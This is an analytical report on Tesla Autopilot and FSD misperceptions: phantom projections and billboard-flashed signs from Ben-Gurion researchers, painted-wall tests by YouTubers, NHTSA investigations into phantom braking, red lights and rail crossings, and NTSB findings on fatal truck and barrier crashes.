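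A loss of 4 mph matters little in traffic moving at walking pace. At a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, it would take 0.3 seconds, too little time for the driver to prevent it. Harder or longer braking would be dangerous on a fast road with another vehicle close behind, but the researchers did not test this. An earlier version of *Phantom of the ADAS*, from January 2020, also lists a more serious response, in which a phantom caused the car to steer into the oncoming lane.

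Besides cameras, the Model X had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which could have detected a body where the pedestrian seemed to stand. *Demo*, a short paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues on the later billboard test, concludes that the car resolved such disagreements between sensors by treating the phantom as real. In the WIRED article, Ben Nassi called this a "better safe than sorry" approach and warned that the alternative would probably cause some accidents.

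Some invented figures show why. Suppose the radar misses one real pedestrian in ten. A car that brakes only when camera and radar agree would then ignore a tenth of the real pedestrians its camera had detected, just to avoid braking for projected images, which it will hardly ever encounter. On those figures, trusting the camera is the better choice, even though the car will brake for a projection. Requiring agreement could be the better choice if the second sensor rarely misses a pedestrian.

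Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, told WIRED that lidar "would not have been susceptible" and that the attack would have failed on most truly autonomous cars. His argument is convincing for the pedestrian, since there was nothing there for a laser to hit. It is weaker for road signs, because real signs are also flat and the car needs a camera to read them. Lidar could detect a solid billboard, but it could not determine whether a stop sign on the billboard was meant for traffic. The researchers did not test any car with lidar.

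### Half a second in an advertisement

By the time the group tested HW3, Teslas had begun to respond to stop signs. The researchers inserted a stop sign into a McDonald's advertisement for half a second and played it on a closed road on their campus, using a television in place of a roadside billboard. The Model X approached on Autopilot and stopped. The Mobileye 630 also responded to signs hidden in advertisements, but it only gave the driver a false notification.

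According to Nassi and colleagues, the television stood "in the middle of the road", which could mean halfway along the road or directly in the car's path. If it stood in the path, any careful driver would have stopped for the television itself. The car's display, which showed the stop sign, is therefore better evidence than the stop.

The researchers also measured how long a sign had to be visible for the Tesla to detect it reliably. They showed the car a stop sign for periods from about 0.04 seconds to one second and counted how often it detected the sign. It detected every sign shown for longer than 0.42 seconds, though a shorter flash could still succeed on some attempts. The reported figure for the Mobileye 630 is 0.125 seconds, close to the 0.1 seconds in the drone work.

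These times are much longer than the "few milliseconds" in the abstract of *Phantom of the ADAS*. Anyone looking straight at a screen will see an image that lasts 0.42 seconds. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told WIRED that the driver "won't even notice at all". That is more plausible for a driver watching the road than for one who has glanced at the billboard. The group did look for parts of the picture that attract little attention.

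How long the software waits before acting on a detection is a design choice, and a longer wait is more dangerous when the detection is a person than when it is a sign. A car travelling at 50 km/h (31 mph) that can read a real stop sign from 70 metres has about 5 seconds before reaching it. The software could wait for a full second of steady detections and still have room to stop gently. If it waited an extra second before reacting to a child who had stepped off the kerb, the car would travel another 14 metres in that time. Waiting longer would therefore be a practical defence against flashed images of signs, but too dangerous to use against flashed images of pedestrians. Even for signs, the defence would be partial, because someone who controlled a billboard could show the image for longer, at the risk that more people would notice.

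According to Paganini's article, also titled *Phantom of the ADAS*, the researchers had kept both companies informed by email since their early experiments. Tesla answered them, as it had answered the work on stickers, that Autopilot is only for "a fully attentive driver" with hands on the wheel. Mirsky replied that people do not use it that way. Even if they did, this would solve only part of the problem, because an attentive driver can cancel unnecessary braking by pressing the accelerator, but the driver of the car behind cannot, and does not know why the Tesla is slowing down.

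### Four networks that check whether a sign is real

Nassi and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no extra sensor. Their system, GhostBusters, takes an object that the detector has already found and passes it to four small neural networks, each of which deals with one aspect:

- context: whether a sign belongs in these surroundings, judged with the sign itself blanked out
- surface: whether brickwork, leaves or some other texture shows through
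- light: whether the sign is brighter than a real one would be
- depth: how the sign and its surroundings move between frames, much as in the calculation about the painted wall

A further network combines the four results and classifies the sign as real or fake.

In the researchers' test, GhostBusters missed 0.6% of the phantoms and rejected no real signs, while a single network trained for the same job missed 2.4%. When the researchers paired GhostBusters with seven published sign detectors, the share of phantoms that fooled them fell from around 90% to below 1% on average. They also attacked GhostBusters with eight known methods, and its four networks together were much harder to fool than any one of them alone. Each check took 1.2 milliseconds, but on a desktop graphics card rather than a car's computer.

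The most important result for drivers is that no real signs were dismissed as fakes, because dismissing a real stop sign may be worse than obeying a fake one. But the test had only 5,108 images, from the same collections as the training images. If half showed real signs, zero errors would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 1 in 850. At that rate, a driver might not meet an error for weeks, but a large fleet would produce many every day.

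The researchers also tested only road signs, using images collected at night and fakes projected onto nine surfaces. The depth check should help least with signs, since real ones are flat. It should expose a projected pedestrian more easily, but the published accuracy does not cover that case. GhostBusters also checks only objects that a detector has already found, so it could not flag a wall that the detector failed to distinguish from road.

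### Rober's six scenarios

Rober, a former NASA engineer with about 65 million subscribers, published his video *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?* on 15 March 2025. In it, he tested a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot and a Lexus RX prototype with lidar, lent by the lidar maker Luminar, by driving each towards a child-sized dummy in six situations. *Tesla Autopilot Fails Wile E. Coyote Test* (Glon, 2025) and the other main accounts omit the Tesla's hardware generation and software version.

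| Scenario | Model Y on Autopilot | Lexus with lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy standing in the road | Stopped | Stopped |
| Dummy running into the road | Stopped | Stopped |
| Dummy with bright lights facing the car | Stopped | Stopped |
| Dummy in thick artificial fog | Hit the dummy | Stopped |
| Dummy in heavy artificial rain | Hit the dummy | Stopped |
| Dummy behind a painted wall | Drove through the wall | Stopped |

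The Tesla passed the test with bright lights, although glare is one of the conditions in which cameras might have done badly. It failed in extreme fog and rain. Electrek's *Everyone's missing the point of the Tesla Vision vs. LiDAR* calls the levels "quite biblical" and suggests that cameras would probably have coped better with ordinary fog or rain. That is plausible, but Rober did not try lighter fog, so the video does not show how thick the fog had to be before the Tesla missed the dummy.

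The Lexus result in the rain is also less clear than the table makes it look. TweakTown's *Tesla Autopilot crash test against wall painted to look like a road* notes that neither car's screen showed the dummy through the water, and that the Lexus stopped just before reaching it. The Lexus may have detected the dummy late or stopped for the water itself. A car that stops for dense spray would pass this test, but might brake unnecessarily behind a lorry on a wet motorway. Rober ran no scenario in which the car should have kept going, so his tests could not reveal false detections by either car.

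The foam wall spanned the full width of the road and the test took place in clear daylight, so the Tesla's cameras had a good view, but the software failed to interpret it correctly. Rober argued, in Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*, that a person would notice small visual inconsistencies and stop. Most people probably would, but the test didn't include a driver who was unaware of the wall. Glon guessed that many other camera-based systems would have failed too, though the video included only one.

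### What the uncut footage settles

Within days, Tesla supporters accused Rober of faking the crash. Stills from the video showed a screen without the coloured lane graphics that appear when Autopilot is on. Rober responded by releasing uncut footage of the crash. According to Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash*, he accelerates to about 40 mph, fumbles the double tap on the stalk that turns on Autopilot, and succeeds on the second try. Autopilot then switches off a fraction of a second before the car hits the wall.

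Rober wrote that he did not know why Autopilot switched off 17 frames before impact, but that "my feet weren't touching the brake or gas", according to NDTV's *YouTuber Puts Elon Musk's Tesla's Autopilot Mode To Crash Test*. Some viewers suspected that his hands had turned the wheel hard enough to disengage the system, which his remark about his feet does not address. The cause makes little difference, because the car was already too close to stop when Autopilot switched off. At common video rates of 24 to 60 frames a second, 17 frames last between 0.28 and 0.71 seconds, and a car at 40 mph travels between 5 and 13 metres in that time. Even braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, a car takes 20 metres to stop from that speed.

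The late switch-off suggests that something in the car eventually detected the wall. Carscoops mentions Rober's suggestion that it was the ultrasonic parking sensors. That would fit a distance of 5 metres but hardly one of 13, and it assumes that this Model Y still had those sensors. Hawkins (2025) notes in *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird* that NHTSA had already found 16 crashes in which Autopilot switched off less than a second before impact. Critics suspect that Tesla designed it this way to avoid blame. NHTSA found no evidence of such a motive, and Tesla counts any crash within five seconds of disengagement as an Autopilot crash.

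Automatic emergency braking, which does not depend on Autopilot, also did not stop the car for a wall across the entire road. That failure needs explaining even if Autopilot was off.

A more serious objection concerns the editing. Tesla North's *Busted* (2025) quotes a viewer who noticed that Rober engages Autopilot at 39 mph in the published video, but at 42 mph and much closer to the wall in the crash footage. Rober acknowledged that he had combined different takes to keep the video compelling. Engaging Autopilot later gave it less time to stop the car, but probably enough. Hawkins says Rober engaged it a few seconds before the crash. At 42 mph, a car travels 56 metres in three seconds, and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 29 metres.

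The uncut footage of one crash doesn't show what happened on the other takes. If the Tesla braked for the wall on some of them, the video would still prove that the car could fail to detect the wall, but would exaggerate how often it did. Rober could settle this by publishing every approach with its result. Hawkins raises two smaller doubts, about an apparently altered phone in one shot and the cartoonish shape of the hole in the wall. A pre-cut hole implies that the crew expected a crash, but so does their decision to build the wall out of foam.

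Luminar's part in the video also drew suspicion. Its logo appears throughout, and the company promoted the video on its website before taking the promotion down. Its shares rose from $5.05 to $8.35 in the week after publication, which Electrek attributes mainly to new attention from Tesla investors. According to the video's description, Luminar provided the car but paid nothing, and the video is not a paid promotion. Even without payment, the comparison was not neutral, because Luminar's prototype was tested against a production car in several scenarios that favour lidar. This matters when comparing the two cars, but it does not provide another explanation for why the Tesla drove through the wall.

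Rober tested Autopilot rather than FSD. Brad Templeton, a writer and consultant on self-driving cars, had called the test wrong for this reason, and a reader objected on his blog (2025) that many Teslas on the road were not brand new. Templeton answered that nobody should expect Autopilot to handle such a scene, and that Rober had gone to great effort to test "something that stopped mattering years ago". Both points are reasonable, because the reader was concerned with what the cars on the road would do and Templeton with what Tesla's best software could do. Rober used the phrase "self driving car" in his title, which made it easy for viewers to confuse the two. Hawkins observed that FSD uses the same cameras and might have made the same mistake, while PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* (2025) said there was no way to know.

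### Kyle Paul's repeat with FSD

Kyle Paul, a YouTuber who owns a Tesla, ran his own wall test within about a week of Rober's. He printed a wall to match the road it stood on and approached it on a closed course with FSD engaged every time. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports the hardware and software of both cars he used, which makes his test more useful than Rober's for comparing generations.

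The first was a 2022 Model Y with HW3 and FSD version 12.5.4.2. It failed to brake for the wall on each of several attempts, and Paul had to brake himself because a truck was holding the wall up. Version 12.6 was available for HW3, but Dnistran did not expect the difference to matter much. The second, a Cybertruck with HW4 and FSD 13, showed the wall on its screen early and stopped without help on every run.

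The Model Y's result answers much of the complaint about Autopilot, because at least one version of FSD, on hardware Tesla had sold only three years earlier, made the same error. The result also suggests that better software for estimating occupied space would not fully solve the problem. FSD's occupancy network has to infer obstacles from the same images, so if it mistakes a picture of a road for a real one, it will mark the space as empty.

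The Cybertruck's success is evidence that cameras alone can be enough, as the calculation about the growing hills suggests. But although a single failure proves that failure is possible, a few successes don't rule it out. Had the Cybertruck stopped on five runs out of five, its true success rate against that wall could still plausibly have been as low as 55%. Even that figure assumes the runs are independent, and repeated approaches to one wall on one day are nearly the same trial. A different picture, or the same one in softer light, might have given a different result.

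The test also doesn't show what made the difference, because Paul changed the cameras, computer, software and vehicle all at once. A printed road lines up with the real one from only one viewpoint, and a Cybertruck's windscreen camera sits higher than a Model Y's, so the edges of the picture may have been more obvious from the Cybertruck. Running FSD 13 in a HW4 Model Y would remove the difference in camera height, and trying several walls would show whether the improvement held for other pictures.

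Both videos date from March 2025, and their results may not apply to software that Tesla has released since. Paul also left out the scenarios that drivers are more likely to meet. Carscoops points out that he did not test FSD with a dummy or in the rain, so he did not repeat the conditions in which Rober's Tesla hit a child-sized figure with no painted wall in front of it.

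## Which ordinary scenes has the car misread without any tampering?

Tesla owners have reported many misreadings on ordinary roads, with no tape, projector or painted wall involved. The best figures are for phantom braking, because NHTSA collected complaints about it for more than four years. Cars have also misread the moon, a truckload of traffic lights and a billboard, mostly with mild results. Reports of cars on FSD running red lights and driving through railway barriers are more serious, but it is harder to tell whether perception was at fault.

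### Phantom braking on sunny highways

On 16 February 2022 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE22002), the first stage of a defect investigation, into unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It covered about 416,000 cars at the time, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). By 29 June 2026, when the agency closed the case, that number had grown to 695,000, and owners had sent in 1,182 complaints, about one for every 590 cars.

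In a typical case described in NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a car travelling at highway speed on Autopilot, FSD or cruise control lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many of the complaints mention sunshine and shadows on the road. A shadow across the lane has a sharp edge, like an obstacle, so a false detection is a likely explanation, though the summary does not identify what the system registered.

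A car that loses 10 mph in three seconds slows gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, but losing 20 mph in one second takes 8.9 metres per second squared, close to the hardest braking that tyres allow on a dry road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the slowing. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA found no collisions.

A rough calculation makes that plausible. If the driver behind brakes just as hard after a delay, the gap shrinks by the speed the Tesla lost multiplied by the delay. For a loss of 20 mph (8.9 metres per second) and a reaction time of 1.35 seconds, that is 12 metres. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a driver one second behind starts with a gap of 31 metres and ends with 19 metres. A driver following at 10 metres would hit the Tesla. Phantom braking of this kind is therefore mainly dangerous when someone is tailgating.

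Complaints began to rise in November 2021, some months after Tesla started dropping radar from these models. NHTSA writes that some of the behaviour in Tesla's own data "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone. This is better evidence than the unnamed sources in earlier press reports, but Tesla changed the software along with the sensors, so the timing cannot show whether the missing radar was the cause.

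Tesla released software updates 2022.4.5.1 in February 2022 and 2022.4.5.17 in March to reduce the unexpected slowing. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The set of cars was fixed by then, so a drop in new cars does not explain the decline, but some owners may have stopped using cruise control or stopped reporting the problem.

The complaints did not stop immediately after the updates. The closing summary lists 314 complaints up to the day the case opened (the opening document lists 354). If the later yearly figures also cover complaints to the agency, about 800 of the 1,182 must have arrived between that day and the end of 2023. Some of these were probably about older events, since NHTSA found that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Monthly complaint counts therefore depend on publicity as well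 as on how often the cars braked.

Most drivers never wrote to NHTSA. Tesla held 25,731 reports, nearly 22 times as many as NHTSA received directly. The summary lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers but does not show which reports they belong to. If they cover all the reports, each car accounts for about seven on average. That would fit the 2022 complaints, in which drivers said the braking often recurred within a single drive.

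NHTSA closed the case without any action by Tesla, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) also gives the steep drop in incidents as a reason. The agency said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect, and it may return to the matter.

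Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show why a full stop would be more serious. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* reports that one Tesla stopped on a freeway in Arizona and another in Florida, and other vehicles hit them. Crash reports suggest that driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of each impact, but that does not establish why the cars stopped. A false detection may have been the cause, but Tesla's system also stops the car when a driver stops responding to its warnings. The Florida car was a 2020 Model 3, so PE22002 did not cover it.

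### The moon, a truck and a billboard

In April 2020 Tesla released Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, a beta feature that owners had to switch on. According to the Model S manual page of the same name, the car slows for every traffic light it detects, even a green one, unless the driver confirms that it should continue. Owners soon filmed their cars responding to other things. The published accounts give dates for these cases but not the software version.

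| What the car misread | Date | Car | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger King sign, as a stop sign | Soon after April 2020 | Tesla on a 40 mph road | Began to slow, then carried on |
| Red letters on a flag, as traffic lights | October 2020 | Model 3 | Displayed the lights |
| Stop sign printed on a billboard, as a real one | April 2021 | Model 3 | Stopped completely, more than once |
| Traffic lights carried on a truck, as lights over the road | June 2021 | Model 3 at about 80 mph | Displayed the lights |
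| Low yellow moon, as a yellow traffic light | July 2021 | Unidentified model | Displayed the light and hesitated slightly |

On 23 July 2021, Tesla owner Jordan Nelson posted a video of his car mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. The speed on the screen did not seem to change, and Nelson described the effect as a slight hesitation, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*. Levin notes in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* that the moon was unusually yellow and low, and that another owner posted a similar video.

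Mistaking the moon for a traffic light is understandable in a single frame. The moon appears about half a degree wide, the same as a 30-centimetre traffic light lens seen from 33 metres. But a car at 65 mph (105 km/h) would pass a real light at that distance in just over a second, while the moon would stay ahead at the same size. Comparing frames would have exposed the mistake, as with the painted wall.

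The truck case is odder because the objects really were traffic lights. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* reports that they were switched off and that the truck was carrying them down the highway. On the Tesla's screen, a stream of lights seemed to fly out of the truck and over the car. *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021), a blog post about the video, says one could argue that the computer was right.

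The car correctly identified the objects on the truck as traffic lights but got their movement wrong. The system apparently treated traffic lights as stationary, which they almost always are, so it placed each one at a fixed point on the road and then detected the same lights again further on. The car does not seem to have braked. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun* called it lucky that the truck was not carrying stop signs.

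The flag outside a Coop petrol station also caused only a display error. *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light* (Schrader, 2020) describes how the flag's rounded red letters appeared on the car's screen as lights that flickered as the wind moved the fabric. One would expect this flicker if the detection scores kept crossing a threshold.

Andy Weedman's Model 3 kept braking at the same spot in the middle of a road because of a billboard reminding drivers to stop for school buses. The billboard showed a stop sign beside an enormous police officer, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*. Because the car repeated the mistake, this is stronger evidence than a single clip. The billboard is an accidental counterpart to the stop sign that the Ben-Gurion researchers hid in an advertisement.

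The Burger King error was harder to reproduce. The chain turned it into an advertising campaign in June 2020 and offered free burgers to drivers whose cars made the same mistake. Several owners posted pictures, but Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs* notes that none had recreated the error.

### Red lights

Failing to stop for a real signal is more dangerous than stopping for a billboard. On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened another preliminary evaluation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars on FSD. It covers about 2.88 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

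In six of those crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four caused injuries. Another 18 complaints and one media report describe cars that did not stop fully, did not stay stopped, or showed the wrong signal colour on the screen. Other reports describe cars that entered oncoming lanes or went straight from a turn-only lane.

The wrong colour on the screen is the clearest sign of a perception failure, because the display is the closest an owner can get to seeing what the system detected. Some of the cars that crashed had first come to a complete stop. A car that stops at a red light has probably detected it, so moving off afterwards looks more like a planning error. But perception could still be responsible if the system stopped detecting the red light after the car stopped, or mistook another lane's green arrow for the signal for its own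 lane.

Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so random noise in the images is an unlikely cause. Something about the place must have misled the system repeatedly, perhaps the position of the lights or an error in the map. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since addressed the problem there. Tesla could have done this by correcting the map or by training the system further on the scene, so the repair doesn't show which part had failed.

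In *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, a letter dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA asks Tesla for the records that could settle such questions. For every crash, Tesla must provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. It must show how the system classified the signals, whether the classification was accurate and whether it conflicted with the map. NHTSA asks separately what the system planned to do. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports.

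Tesla got two deadline extensions, according to Electrek (2026). Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that the case was still a preliminary evaluation in early September 2026 and had not led to a recall. Sina also writes that investigators had inferred from the complete stops that the fault might lie in decision-making, but that inference appears in neither NHTSA's opening summary nor its letter.

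The agency is especially interested in whether a driver can supervise such behaviour. A car that pulls away at 2 metres per second squared covers only 1.8 metres in the 1.35 seconds a driver might need to react, so a driver watching the light could usually stop it before it reached cross traffic. But drivers have little reason to keep watching while the car is stopped at a red light.

### Railway crossings

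The December letter also added violations at railway crossings to the definition of the alleged defect. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal had asked for an investigation in September, in a letter published by Markey's office (2025). They cited an Ohio driver whose Tesla went through a crossing arm on FSD, although the warning lights had been flashing for several seconds. NBC News had found more than 40 social media reports of trouble at crossings, and four of the six drivers it interviewed supplied video, according to Electrek (2026). In Pennsylvania, a Model 3 on FSD drove onto the tracks, and a train hit it after its occupants had got out.

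In March 2026, a Model 3 on FSD drove through a crossing arm near West Covina, California, at 23 mph (37 km/h). In April, Electrek (2026) reported a Texas case in which a car broke through a crossing gate seconds ahead of a train, and the owner had to accelerate hard to clear the tracks.

The August case has the best-documented software version. Lei Xing, a car journalist, was using FSD 14.3.7, then Tesla's newest release for HW4 cars. His dashcam video shows the car approaching a crossing at 9 mph (14 km/h) with the signals flashing and a train coming. It slowed and then tried to cross, and Lei braked. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026) concludes that the software still cannot reliably recognise such a scene. (The same article describes all 58 reports that opened PE25012 as crashes, but only 14 were.)

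Video of a car slowing at a crossing does not show whether it detected the lights or the train and then planned badly, or slowed for the crossing itself and missed both. The West Covina car did not start braking until after it had hit the arm, which suggests a missed detection more strongly. Crossings are particularly difficult for a camera because the arm is thin and the warning lights flash. A single frame may catch a lamp while it is dark, so the software has to connect several frames to tell a flashing signal from one that is off.

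### Fewer missed obstacles, more false braking

Stopping for a billboard and driving through a crossing arm are opposite errors, and changing the detection threshold makes one less common and the other more common. In the invented example below, a fleet encounters 1,000 real obstacles and 100,000 harmless scenes that look somewhat like obstacles, such as dark shadows across the lane. Each car brakes for everything that scores above the threshold.

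| Detection threshold | Real obstacles missed | Harmless scenes braked for | Share of braking that was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 20 | 100 | 91% |
| 0.70 | 100 | 10 | 99% |

At a threshold of 0.50, the car brakes 1,080 times, 980 of them for real obstacles. Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 is worthwhile because the car detects 80 more obstacles and brakes unnecessarily only 90 more times. If the threshold is lowered again to 0.30, the car detects just 15 more obstacles and brakes unnecessarily 900 more times, or 60 times for each additional obstacle. This is worthwhile only if missing an obstacle does more than 60 times as much harm as braking unnecessarily.

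NHTSA found no collisions behind its 1,182 complaints about phantom braking, whereas missing a single train can kill everyone in the car. Levin similarly says it is arguably safer for a Tesla to recognise too many signals than too few. Tesla's original traffic light feature took this approach to an extreme by slowing even for green lights and leaving the decision to the driver. FSD is supposed to drive through intersections without the driver's confirmation, so it has to determine which lights to obey.

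However, frequent false alarms also affect how drivers respond. At a threshold of 0.30, half of all braking is unnecessary. A driver who has learned to press the accelerator whenever the car slows may do the same when there is a real obstacle. False alarms also increase with the number of harmless scenes. If the fleet met a million harmless scenes instead of 100,000, even a threshold of 0.50 would produce 1,000 false alarms and 980 correct ones.

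The trade-off also affects how to interpret the decline in phantom braking after 2022. If Tesla improved the network so that shadows scored lower and obstacles did not, the cars became better in both respects. If it mainly raised a threshold, they braked less for shadows but also missed more obstacles. NHTSA's summary does not describe what the updates changed, and complaints about unnecessary braking cannot show how many obstacles the cars missed.

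As with the false lane, a map could help by showing that there is no intersection at Weedman's billboard. Training the car to ignore stop signs on billboards would be riskier because, as Jalopnik points out, it might then also ignore a real stop sign in front of a billboard.

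## Why did the system miss trucks, barriers and parked emergency vehicles?

In three fatal crashes between 2016 and 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck or a barrier at about 70 mph (113 km/h) without braking. Other Teslas ran into fire engines and police cars that had stopped in the road at the scene of an earlier crash. The best evidence comes from NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates selected crashes and recommends changes but cannot order them. Their records point to several causes. Tesla had not designed its early system to detect a truck crossing the road, the cars often registered a stationary vehicle only just before hitting it, and one car steered out of its lane towards a barrier. In nearly all of these crashes, the driver did not react in time either.

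### A truck across the highway at Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 2015 Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, at 74 mph (119 km/h), 9 mph over the limit. An oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which tore off its roof and killed the driver.

The car had HW1, with a single forward camera, a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's logs contained no sign that the system had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Autopilot did not slow down, the collision warning did not sound and automatic emergency braking did not activate, although both safety features were switched on. Only Tesla's software could read these logs, so the investigators relied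 on the company to interpret them.

Poor visibility is an unlikely explanation. The weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem. Investigators recovered images from the car's camera, but none showed the crash, so they could not check how the trailer had appeared in the camera's images.

The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". Tesla had built its collision avoidance to detect vehicles travelling ahead in the same lane, which the camera views from behind. The side of a trailer looks different and has a wide gap underneath. If the camera detected something it could not classify as a vehicle, the car would brake only if the radar detected it too. The newer Model X that the Ben-Gurion researchers tested braked for a projected image of a pedestrian, which no radar could have detected, so in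 that car Tesla evidently did not require radar confirmation for objects the camera recognised.

Other carmakers' systems had the same limitation. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none had designed emergency braking to handle crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. On a test track, neither a Model S nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. This finding was reasonable as a judgement on whether the system worked as designed, but it did not address whether drivers understood which situations the system was not designed to handle.

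This driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings and sounded a chime after six of them, and each time he responded before a second chime. His last action was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash.

The driver had enough time to react. The road crested 345 metres before the impact, so he could see the intersection for up to 10.4 seconds. The truck began to turn only after the car had passed the crest, which left him less time to respond to the turn. But firm braking at 6 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in 91 metres, a distance it covered in under 3 seconds at the speed it was travelling.

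The NTSB states a probable cause for each crash but does not assign fault. In this crash, it named the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. The NTSB did not include the missed detection in the probable cause. Investigators treated it as a known limit of the technology, which the driver should have allowed for and the design should have made harder to forget.

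Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads. Highway 27A has intersections and driveways, but the software classed it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph (145 km/h) there. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for. In September 2016 Tesla shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel, and Musk said radar would play a larger part in detecting objects, according to The Trucker. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

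### The same crash at Delray Beach

On 1 March 2019, just before sunrise, a 2018 Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph (111 km/h) on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. A truck came out of a farm's access road, slowed for the stop sign without stopping, and crossed the highway at about 11 mph (18 km/h). The car went under the trailer and lost its roof, and its driver died.

By then Tesla had replaced most of the equipment involved at Williston. Cars of this age had HW2.5, with eight cameras, a radar, ultrasonic sensors and Tesla's own vision software in place of Mobileye's. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in Fortune (2019), neither the data nor the videos showed any evasive action by the driver or the system. The system would have driven on if it had missed the truck, or if it had detected the truck but not classified it as a threat.

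The system had little time to start braking. Suppose that about 14 metres of the truck had already passed in front of the car when they collided, as at Williston. At 11 mph that takes 2.8 seconds, during which the Model 3 covered 87 metres. Stopping from 69 mph at 6 metres per second squared takes 79 metres. The car could therefore have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as the truck entered its lane, but not if it had braked more than about a quarter of a second later. An attentive driver could have braked earlier by noticing that the truck was not going to stop at its sign.

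According to Automotive Fleet, the driver had engaged Autopilot only about 10 seconds before the collision, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for just under 8 seconds. Stricter steering-wheel monitoring might not have helped him. The European rule that the NTSB had cited after Williston was much stricter than Tesla's practice, but even that rule allowed 15 seconds of hands-off driving before the first warning.

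The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It says Tesla contributed by not limiting Autopilot to suitable conditions, and NHTSA by not developing a way to check such limits. The NTSB had recommended both measures after Williston.

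Tesla told the investigators that limits on where Autopilot can operate were inappropriate for a Level 2 system, because the driver is responsible for deciding where to use it, according to The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla’s ‘Completely Inadequate’ Tech*. This is consistent with the definition of Level 2, but the car already used map and satellite data to identify the type of road, so Tesla could have enforced its own advice. A driver who has used Autopilot for months without trouble on roads the manual warns against will find the warning less convincing than their own experience.

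### Lane markings that led to a barrier

No other driver created the danger in the crash at Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. A 2017 Model X was travelling south in a carpool lane on US Highway 101, next to a lane that splits off as a left-hand exit. A paved triangle called a gore separates the two lanes and ends at a concrete barrier. The car steered left into the gore and hit the already damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h). The driver, Apple engineer Walter Huang, died of his injuries.

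The car had the same kinds of sensor as the Model 3 at Delray Beach. It left its lane, probably because its system misread the triangular gore as part of the lane. A gore has a painted line on each side, so it can look like a gradually widening lane, especially where the real lane's markings are worn. False markings had a similar effect in the sticker test, but here the lines were the highway authority's own.

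The car then failed to stop for the barrier and was gaining speed when it crashed, according to Willems (2018) in *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View*. Cruise control speeds up when it registers no slower vehicle ahead, so the acceleration suggests that the system had not registered the barrier as an obstacle. The Model S manual, quoted in the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), warned that cruise control "cannot detect all objects" and might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph (80 km/h).

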